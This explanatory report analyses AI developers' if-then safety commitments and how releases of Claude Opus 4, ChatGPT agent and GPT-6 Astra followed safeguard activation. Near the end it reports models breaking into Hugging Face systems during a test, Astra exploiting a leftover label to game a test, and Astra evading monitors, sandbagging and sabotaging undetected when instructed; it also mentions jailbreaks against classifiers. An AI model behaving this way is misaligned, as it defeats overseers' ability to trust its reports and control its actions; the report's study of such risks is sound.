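# Safety commitments that permit AI deployment once safeguards are in place

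## How conditional safety commitments work

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have published rules for deciding when a new model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Most of these rules are if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place or delay the model. X is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability that triggers the requirement. Y is a set of safeguards that make it less likely that the model will be misused or stolen, or will act harmfully. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework of this kind. Developers have released models on this basis since May 2025, when Anthropic first activated, or put into force, its stricter set of safeguards for a model.

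A conditional safety commitment bars a developer from deploying an AI system until safeguards are in place. Once they are, the commitment no longer prevents deployment and in that sense permits it. This permission comes from the developer's own rule and has no legal force unless a statute provides it.

### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained one commitment in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote the example himself instead of copying one from a company's policy, so that commercial and legal concerns would not shape it.

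Karnofsky's example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A person with the right experience could make some of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Few people have that experience, and very few of them want to use it to kill. However, an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging photographs and video, though researchers were still testing this claim when Karnofsky wrote. A model with the same skill could coach anyone with access to it. The risk also depends on conditions outside AI. For example, tight enough control of DNA synthesis might prevent even a well-advised novice from making a biological weapon.

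Karnofsky calls the threshold a tripwire. A model reaches it when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. He left the meaning of "catastrophically damaging" open, but offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference. Raising the bar for the damage or for the person's chance of success would exempt more models from extra safeguards, and Karnofsky accepted that the wisdom of any such commitment depends on details like these.

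If a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or store the model until it can. Models below the tripwire face no extra requirements.

### Tests and the safety buffer

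Developers cannot directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire. Researchers would have to give capable people without relevant expertise some basic equipment, access to the model and an instruction to build and release a weapon, then compare their success with that of a control group that had everything except the model. Developers rely on substitutes instead. The closest are laboratory trials in which novices attempt the hardest steps with a harmless proxy, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans, but these are expensive and slow. Karnofsky also described trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and answers novices' questions over Slack. Researchers can use the transcripts to see where advice matters most and to write questions for quicker automated tests. The most common tests when he wrote were simpler and checked whether a model could answer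 questions about chemistry and biology.

Quick question-based tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to give competent help with weapons, provided that the testers tried hard to get its best performance. A model that does well may have memorized similar questions, or may have textbook knowledge but be little help to a novice in a laboratory. By early 2026 this had become a practical problem. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models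 are available by the time such studies end.

A commitment can include a safety buffer, because tests are imprecise and because better prompts, further training or new tools can make a model more capable after testing. The requirement then takes effect when tests suggest that the model is fairly near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it. This distance is hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the danger. A year later, the company conceded in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such distances with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. The size of the buffer therefore depended largely on the developer's judgment.

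### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for ways around the refusals. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain. In 2024, Karnofsky considered reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee that it would be solved by any particular date. A model that refused nearly all requests would avoid giving dangerous help, but it would be of little use.

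Developers therefore add further layers. The most important here is the classifier, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In the plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, the output classifier updates its score while the main model is still writing, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check of the finished answer. Slower, more thorough classifiers check the conversation afterwards, and a response team retrains the system against any new jailbreak. A developer can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. This is difficult because the relevant training data are hard to find in full, and removing them may weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Karnofsky proposed testing the layers through red teaming, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, attacks the safeguards and certifies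 them only if it fails to break through.

Safeguards against misuse do not help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can undo the refusal training with some further training. It is hard to write a precise specification for security against theft, because a single weakness can defeat it. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on guidelines from the research organization RAND that set out the protection needed against different types of attacker.

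Current technology cannot keep deployment safeguards in place once a developer publishes a model's weights, so a strict version of the weapons commitment would rule out open release of any model that reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky saw a case for such a rule but did not insist on it. He thought some risks might be grave enough to justify tighter controls on proprietary models but not grave enough to justify giving up the benefits of open models.

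If the safeguards are late, the company must delay the model. Because the example covers storage as well as release, the delay probably has to begin before the model is finished, with a pause in development at the first warning signs. A company that pauses may fall behind rivals that keep going. Karnofsky therefore included what he called an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the system came close to building more capable models. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments.

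### Origins of the company frameworks

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that works on testing AI systems. Karnofsky worked with METR to define what they called responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, the first such policy from any company, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what more capable models would be like.

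OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. Google DeepMind came third, in May 2024, with its Frontier Safety Framework, which described capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". This commitment was looser than the other two because it listed possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which ones to apply to each capability.

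Governments took up the idea quickly. The program of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 included responsible capability scaling, and in 2024 sixteen companies committed to establishing similar frameworks under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to continue developing and deploying a system only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the system at all. The Seoul text is more abstract than Karnofsky's example. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses the remaining risk itself.

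Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version of its framework days before the Paris meeting and linked it to the Seoul commitments. OpenAI (2025) cited its existing framework when it reported on its progress. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

### Current versions

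The three oldest frameworks have all changed since. The table gives the newest version found of each and the last month it was known to be current.

| Developer and framework | First version | Latest version found | Current at least until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 | September 2026 |
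| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 17, 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | July 2026 |

Anthropic revises its policy most often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version in under five months. In the largest change, version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause.

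OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four grades to two thresholds, High and Critical, and now tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model meets the High threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is close to Karnofsky's tripwire but has no counterpart to his 10 percent. OpenAI may soon replace this version. It promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to its new model in *Path to Astra*, and the posts on its *Safety* page from early October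 to November 9 announce no replacement.

Google DeepMind's latest revision of its Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains alongside its critical capability levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the change as an improvement overall but found that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

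### Aims

Karnofsky presented if-then commitments partly as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support them because they expect the commitments to produce important safeguards soon. People who expect such capabilities late or never can support them too, because they expect the commitments to require little beyond testing. Neither side has to concede anything about the size of the risk. The compromise works best if the tests give clear results, which Anthropic later had trouble getting in biology. When a company cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold and applies the safeguards as a precaution, skeptics have to accept protection against a danger that nobody has demonstrated. Karnofsky also granted that the framework would probably never be cautious enough for people who think the risk is both huge and imminent.

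Conditional commitments were also meant to help companies plan. A company that expects to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can work backwards from that date to decide how many people it needs on security and jailbreak resistance. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as an internal forcing function, making the company do necessary work sooner because the launch of its next model depended on it. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies and compete on the quality of their safeguards.

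The commitments were also meant as a prototype for regulation. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long in the face of large commercial opportunities, and he thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. In the timeline he sketched in 2024, companies would experiment first, industry standards and outside audits would follow after a year or two, and policymakers could then write into law the commitments that had proved practical.

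Part of this has happened. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform those rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new requirements, keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic describes these requirements as transparency frameworks. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the regulation Karnofsky had in mind, which would legally require developers to comply with the tripwires and safeguards themselves.

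## Restriction and permission in the wording of the rules

Whether a developer has a license to deploy depends on the wording of its own rule. It has one, in the sense used here, only if the rule allows it to release a model with a dangerous capability when the required safeguards are in place. A rule against releasing a model without safeguards does not by itself give that permission.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

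Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper put its example in restrictive terms: a model that reaches the tripwire "can only be deployed" under set conditions. With X for the capability and Y for the safeguards, two different rules are possible:

- **Restriction:** if a model has X and Y is not in place, the developer must not deploy it.
- **Permission:** if a model has X and Y is in place, the developer may deploy it.

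The restriction makes Y a necessary condition for release, and the permission makes it a sufficient one. A developer can adopt either rule without the other. The mistake is to derive the permission from the restriction:

1. If Y is not in place, the developer must not deploy the model.
2. Y is in place.
3. Therefore the developer may deploy the model.

A rule against deploying a model without certain safeguards covers only models that lack them. Inferring from it that a model with the safeguards may be deployed is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, an airline that refuses to board anyone without a ticket can still turn away a ticketed passenger who has no visa.

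When a rule forbids something until a condition is met, people often infer that it will be allowed afterward, and they are often right to. A parent who rules out dessert until a child has eaten the vegetables has more or less promised dessert. A company that rules out a launch until its classifiers work may lead its staff and investors to expect a launch once they do, even if it never promised one.

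How much the difference matters depends on what Y is. If Y is a list of measures, a developer can complete the list and still have good reasons to hold the model back. If Y is a result, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", the developer has few safety reasons left to hold the model back once Y is true. The main difficulty is then deciding whether Y is true, and therefore what counts as adequate safeguards.

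### Weak and strong permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also considered the act and a rule allows it. In a library that has no rule about chewing gum but has a sign allowing drinks with lids, chewing gum is weakly permitted and drinks with lids are strongly permitted.

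Once the safeguards are in place, a rule that only restricts deployment gives the developer weak permission to release the model, provided no other rule forbids it. The developer has not decided anything about the model. With strong permission, the developer has decided in advance that the safeguards are enough, so an employee who wants a delay has to argue against a published rule. Neither kind of permission requires the developer to release the model.

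A rule can also leave the release to a further decision, for example by a chief executive or a review board. Approval is then a second necessary condition, in addition to having the safeguards in place.

### What the clauses permit

OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced in 2025, stated its deployment rule in two ways. In the shorter version, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The post-mitigation score is OpenAI's rating of the risk that remains after safeguards. "Only" makes a score of medium or below necessary for deployment, but OpenAI could still hold back a model that had one. In the longer version, OpenAI would not continue with deployment of a high-risk model "until" mitigations brought the score back to medium. "Until" means that the ban ends at that point, but not that deployment is then approved.

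The 2023 framework left approval of deployments to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate). A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but leadership could decide without it, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions. In one worked scenario, a model scores "high" for persuasion, mitigations lower the score to "medium", and an outside audit confirms this, if OpenAI can find qualified auditors, before the model is approved. The rule therefore forbids some releases and leaves the rest to a further decision. Other passages favour release. The advisory group was to treat a pause as a last resort, and limiting access to trusted users counted as a possible mitigation, so OpenAI might satisfy the rule by narrowing a release without changing the model.

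The Seoul pledge, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also uses "only if" for its condition on residual risk. It is a promise to write a restriction and contains no permission. A risk can be below the threshold for "intolerable" and still be too high to accept.

Google DeepMind has changed its clause with each version. Under the first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before mitigations were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Either course had to ensure that no model with a critical capability was released without appropriate mitigations, so the hold was only one way to meet the restriction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, objected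 that the document "doesn't contain commitments". That is fair about the hold but too harsh about the requirement for mitigations before release. In the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, the hold became something that a response plan "may involve".

The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), moved closer to permission. Under it, Google DeepMind would deem the risk of a model with a critical misuse capability acceptable for deployment "if, for example," certain conditions held. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dropped "for example", which turned the conditions from illustrations into a test, and it has no clause on holding deployment. The conditions are that the model's weights are adequately secured and that the company assesses the residual risk as acceptable, which makes the test nearly circular. Meeting them is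 sufficient for calling the risk acceptable, but external deployment takes place "only after" an internal governance body has also accepted the residual risk.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm "unless" its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. This sentence only forbids. The policy that the report applied went further. Anthropic wrote there that "we may deploy or store a model if" it met either of two criteria:

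1. The model's capabilities were far enough from the existing thresholds for the ASL-2 safeguards to be appropriate.
2. The model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones.

This is strong permission in von Wright's sense, and the clearest license among these texts. In another passage, Anthropic wrote that once it had determined that it met the ASL-3 requirements and had done the follow-up assessment, "we will proceed to deployment". This wording is firmer because "will" states an intention to deploy rather than leaving the choice open, as "may" does.

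Even this permission depended on the company judging that it had met the conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the person reviewing the evidence about a model's capabilities was a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. The commenter also complained that the policy left almost everything to be decided later, including the tests and the safeguards. If that is right, the policy explicitly permitted deployment under loose conditions. Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026, and Anthropic now keeps its notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

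| Text | Forbids release | Permits release | Further decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | If residual risk is above "medium" | No | Company leadership, subject to the board |
| UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024 | If the company does not expect residual risk to stay below its threshold | No | Each company's own process |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | If a model with a critical capability lacks appropriate mitigations | No | The company chooses a hold or other protocols |
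| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Until a governance body accepts the residual risk | In part: the company deems the risk acceptable under set conditions | Internal governance body |
| Anthropic, policy applied in May 2025 | If the required safeguards are missing | Yes, with ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment | Only on whether the conditions hold |

### A danger that the rule does not list

Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard its rule requires for biological weapons, and its testers then find a different danger that none of its thresholds covers. This could easily happen, because developers track different dangers. For example, Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories that OpenAI now tracks.

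Under a pure restriction, the developer has weak permission at most. Releasing the model would not break the rule, but the developer could not cite the rule as approval. The case is harder under a strong permission. Anthropic's two criteria referred to "existing" thresholds, so a model with ASL-3 safeguards and an unlisted danger could satisfy the second criterion as written. The follow-up assessment might have caught the problem, but in one version of the policy Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require more than ASL-3. The general promise in its May 2025 report had no list of dangers, so if the unlisted danger was catastrophic and uncontrolled, the promise forbade a release that the criteria allowed.

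The sensible reading is that permission to deploy covers only the dangers that the developer assessed. Google DeepMind writes this limit into its framework. The mitigations it describes bring a model to acceptable risk "relative just to the specific" capability level, and other considerations may call for stricter ones. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and gave "unknown unknowns" a separate row on its sample scorecard. Under this reading, safeguards against biological misuse can satisfy the biology rule and still not be enough for release.

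### A model of uncertain capability

The other difficult case arose in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold to rule this out. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the substitute tests, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and continued testing.

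Read literally, the policy's two criteria did not cover this model. Anthropic could not show that the model was far from the threshold, as the first required, or that it had passed the threshold, as the second assumed. But the policy still implied that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, because these were required if the model had passed the threshold and more than required if it had not. This reasoning holds only if the model did not need safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Because its capability was uncertain, it might have needed them, so Anthropic had to determine separately that the model did not require ASL-4, and it did so.

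Without the safeguards, uncertainty should count against release, but whether it does depends on the rule's wording. If a rule applies only "if the model has X", a developer can argue that it does not apply because nobody has shown X. Anthropic's first criterion prevented this argument by requiring the model to be sufficiently far from the threshold. OpenAI's 2023 rule also applied to models that the company forecast would reach "high" risk. A template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets safety margins according to how much uncertainty there is.

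Google DeepMind's current framework gives the company more discretion. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels as a safety buffer. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include updating the threshold. The company may also skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release if its governance body accepts the residual risk.

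### Comparison with ordinary licenses

Driving licenses, drug approvals and building permits all come from an authority other than the applicant, and each has conditions. A license covers certain classes of vehicle, an approval covers stated medical uses, and a permit covers the plans the builder submitted. The authority can also withdraw permission by suspending the driver, pulling the drug from the market or stopping construction. None of these is sufficient for everything its holder might want to do, which matches the narrow reading of a license to deploy. A licensed driver, for example, still may not drive drunk or on a closed road.

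Unless someone outside enforces the rules, the company that wants to release a model also writes the conditions for release, decides whether it has met them and can amend them. The texts differ on withdrawal. After release, Google DeepMind sends important changes to its safety case, the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, back to its governance body, which could lead the company to reconsider. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 safeguards if a model proved to be below the threshold.

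## Models released under newly activated safeguards, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic put stricter safeguards into force and then released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The developers may have released these models because their commitments permitted it once the safeguards were in place, or they may have meant to release them anyway and added safeguards along the way. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what each developer would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

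### Claude Opus 4

Preparation began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic assessed it against the CBRN-3 threshold, which a model reaches when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well short of this threshold, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its next models to be near or past the threshold.

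After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before its policy might require them, and it expected to have to fix the first version. Before releasing the new model, the company also ran a bug bounty that paid outside researchers to find ways past the new classifiers. The bounty tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not require the ASL-3 safeguards.

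The test results for Opus 4 supported a decision Anthropic had already made. Besides its gains on acquiring viruses, the model behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red teamers and was better at using tools and carrying out long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside it, had also improved but did not approach the threshold. Anthropic's activation report describes these differences without giving scores, so it doesn't show how close Opus 4 came to the threshold.

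When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the model's ASL-3 safeguards precautionary. It wrote in its public announcement that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But in the same announcement, Anthropic also required the higher standard for any model it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and Opus 4 was such a model. Under that version of the rule, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards only if further tests had placed it well below the threshold.

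Anthropic made the model generally available with the safeguards on. The classifiers blocked a narrow class of content, which at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the weights. Organizations that Anthropic had vetted could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4, and could return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

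The wording of the rule suggests that Anthropic would have withheld Opus 4 without the safeguards, at least until testing was complete. The release does not confirm this, because the safeguards were ready when the model was, and the announcement mentions no delay. If the safeguards had been late, Anthropic could have held the model back, or it could have kept testing until it felt able to conclude that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Anthropic itself would have judged whether the results were good enough.

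### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can run code and carry out tasks for a user in a web browser. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but conceded in the safety report that accompanied the launch, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice enough to reach this threshold.

OpenAI chose to act on the accumulated improvement across its models. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. OpenAI reasoned that a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor might never see a jump large enough to act on, and could cross the threshold without noticing.

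ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, although the models all beat the average human score of 40 percent. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any OpenAI model but scored below the median of 42 percent among 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5.

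Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. The model still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI also gave novices quizzes on producing two biological agents, abrin and anthrax. On the abrin quiz, novices averaged 44.7 percent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 percent with it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect on their answers. The results offer some reassurance about the product but little evidence about whether the model reached the threshold, because the novices used a version meant for the public as part of a test of the safeguards.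 They might have scored poorly because the model lacked the information or because it refused to provide it.

Before launch, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It also added a two-stage monitor for all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decided whether a response was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

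OpenAI's safeguards covered more than the danger that defines its High threshold in biology. That threshold concerns help to novices, but experts OpenAI consulted also worried about help to trained scientists working with known threats, and OpenAI took measures against that too before launch.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the High classification and found the safeguards sufficient. The group relied on an internal report, of which OpenAI published a summary. In four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but launched the product before sending the institute the updated system for further testing, as it planned to do.

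Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the most direct statement about withholding the model. Fortune (2025) quoted him as believing that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations, even though he could not say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. This is good evidence of how one person at OpenAI saw the choice, but it does not commit the company to anything. OpenAI never had to act on this view because the safeguards were ready. By its own account, the company had been working on biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year.

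Outsiders also had trouble checking whether OpenAI had met all of its conditions. In a forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, a reviewer of companies' safety claims complained that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove such a claim. The system card describes access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring only in general terms. If outsiders can't tell whether a condition was met, a launch is weak evidence that failing to meet the condition would have stopped it.

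### Precaution as standing practice

Precautionary activation means applying the safeguards for a threshold before the developer knows that a model has reached it. This soon became routine at OpenAI. The company classified the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model, as High in biology and chemistry, and repeated almost word for word that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. It also began to plan and test as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

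Uncertainty about biology has persisted, and safeguards that OpenAI first adopted because of doubt about ChatGPT agent have become a normal condition of release. In September 2026, nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again rated a model High for biology as a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI noted that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion.

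There is a good argument for activating safeguards when tests cannot show whether a model needs them. Unneeded safeguards add computing costs and block some legitimate work. The blocking can be considerable. On a deliberately difficult test set for ChatGPT agent, about a third of the examples that the monitor flagged were harmless or low-risk. But omitting safeguards that a model does need could lead to a catastrophe, which would be a worse mistake.

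Applying safeguards as a precaution also helps the developer release a model sooner. Anthropic observed that as a model approaches a capability threshold, it takes longer to determine whether the model has crossed it. With the safeguards in force, the company can release the model and continue studying it afterward, rather than wait until that question is settled.

The developer still has to rule out the next level, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. For ChatGPT agent, specialists from the firm Signature Science tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of its sessions Critical.

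By the time of Astra, it was harder to confirm that a model was below the Critical threshold. Astra scored below that threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests of advanced biological design. But OpenAI described the thresholds for the three new tests as preliminary and difficult to set, and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, partly because unfinished versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. If these tests miss a Critical capability, High safeguards are too weak for the model, and calling them precautionary is falsely reassuring.

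### GPT-6 Astra

The restriction on Astra took effect while the model was still in development. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some for Astra, while it secured its research systems.

On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

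- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could act through software tools. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

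Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, did not restart until August 28.

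Only part of this delay came from the Critical threshold. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI might have tightened its research security after that regardless of Astra's capabilities. The August 7 halt to non-compliant Astra work is more clearly linked to the threshold, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding and gave the finding as the reason.

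On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts monitored the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. In the first test, Astra spent 29 hours building an attack that broke out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a second test, it took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one of them to take control.

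Outside results were slightly less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The first condition in OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the company described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. The designation is OpenAI's own judgment, though if it is wrong, it errs on the side of caution.

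The company took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer on cybersecurity, but after more than a year it still has no firm answer on biology. The difference arises because researchers can safely let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory and see whether the attack works, but have no such direct test for biological weapons. Thresholds may therefore be easier to establish in cybersecurity.

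In the post that announced the Critical finding, OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later, after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership decided. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so there was no higher level to rule out. A far more dangerous model would fall into the same category, so the release decision depended entirely on the judgment that the safeguards were good enough for Astra.

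OpenAI had strengthened several of the safeguards. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky. It also began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions for signs that Astra was acting without authorization, because a model this capable could do serious damage even without a malicious user.

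OpenAI disclosed a weakness in this monitoring on release day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* described these findings as more consequential than the gains OpenAI was promoting.

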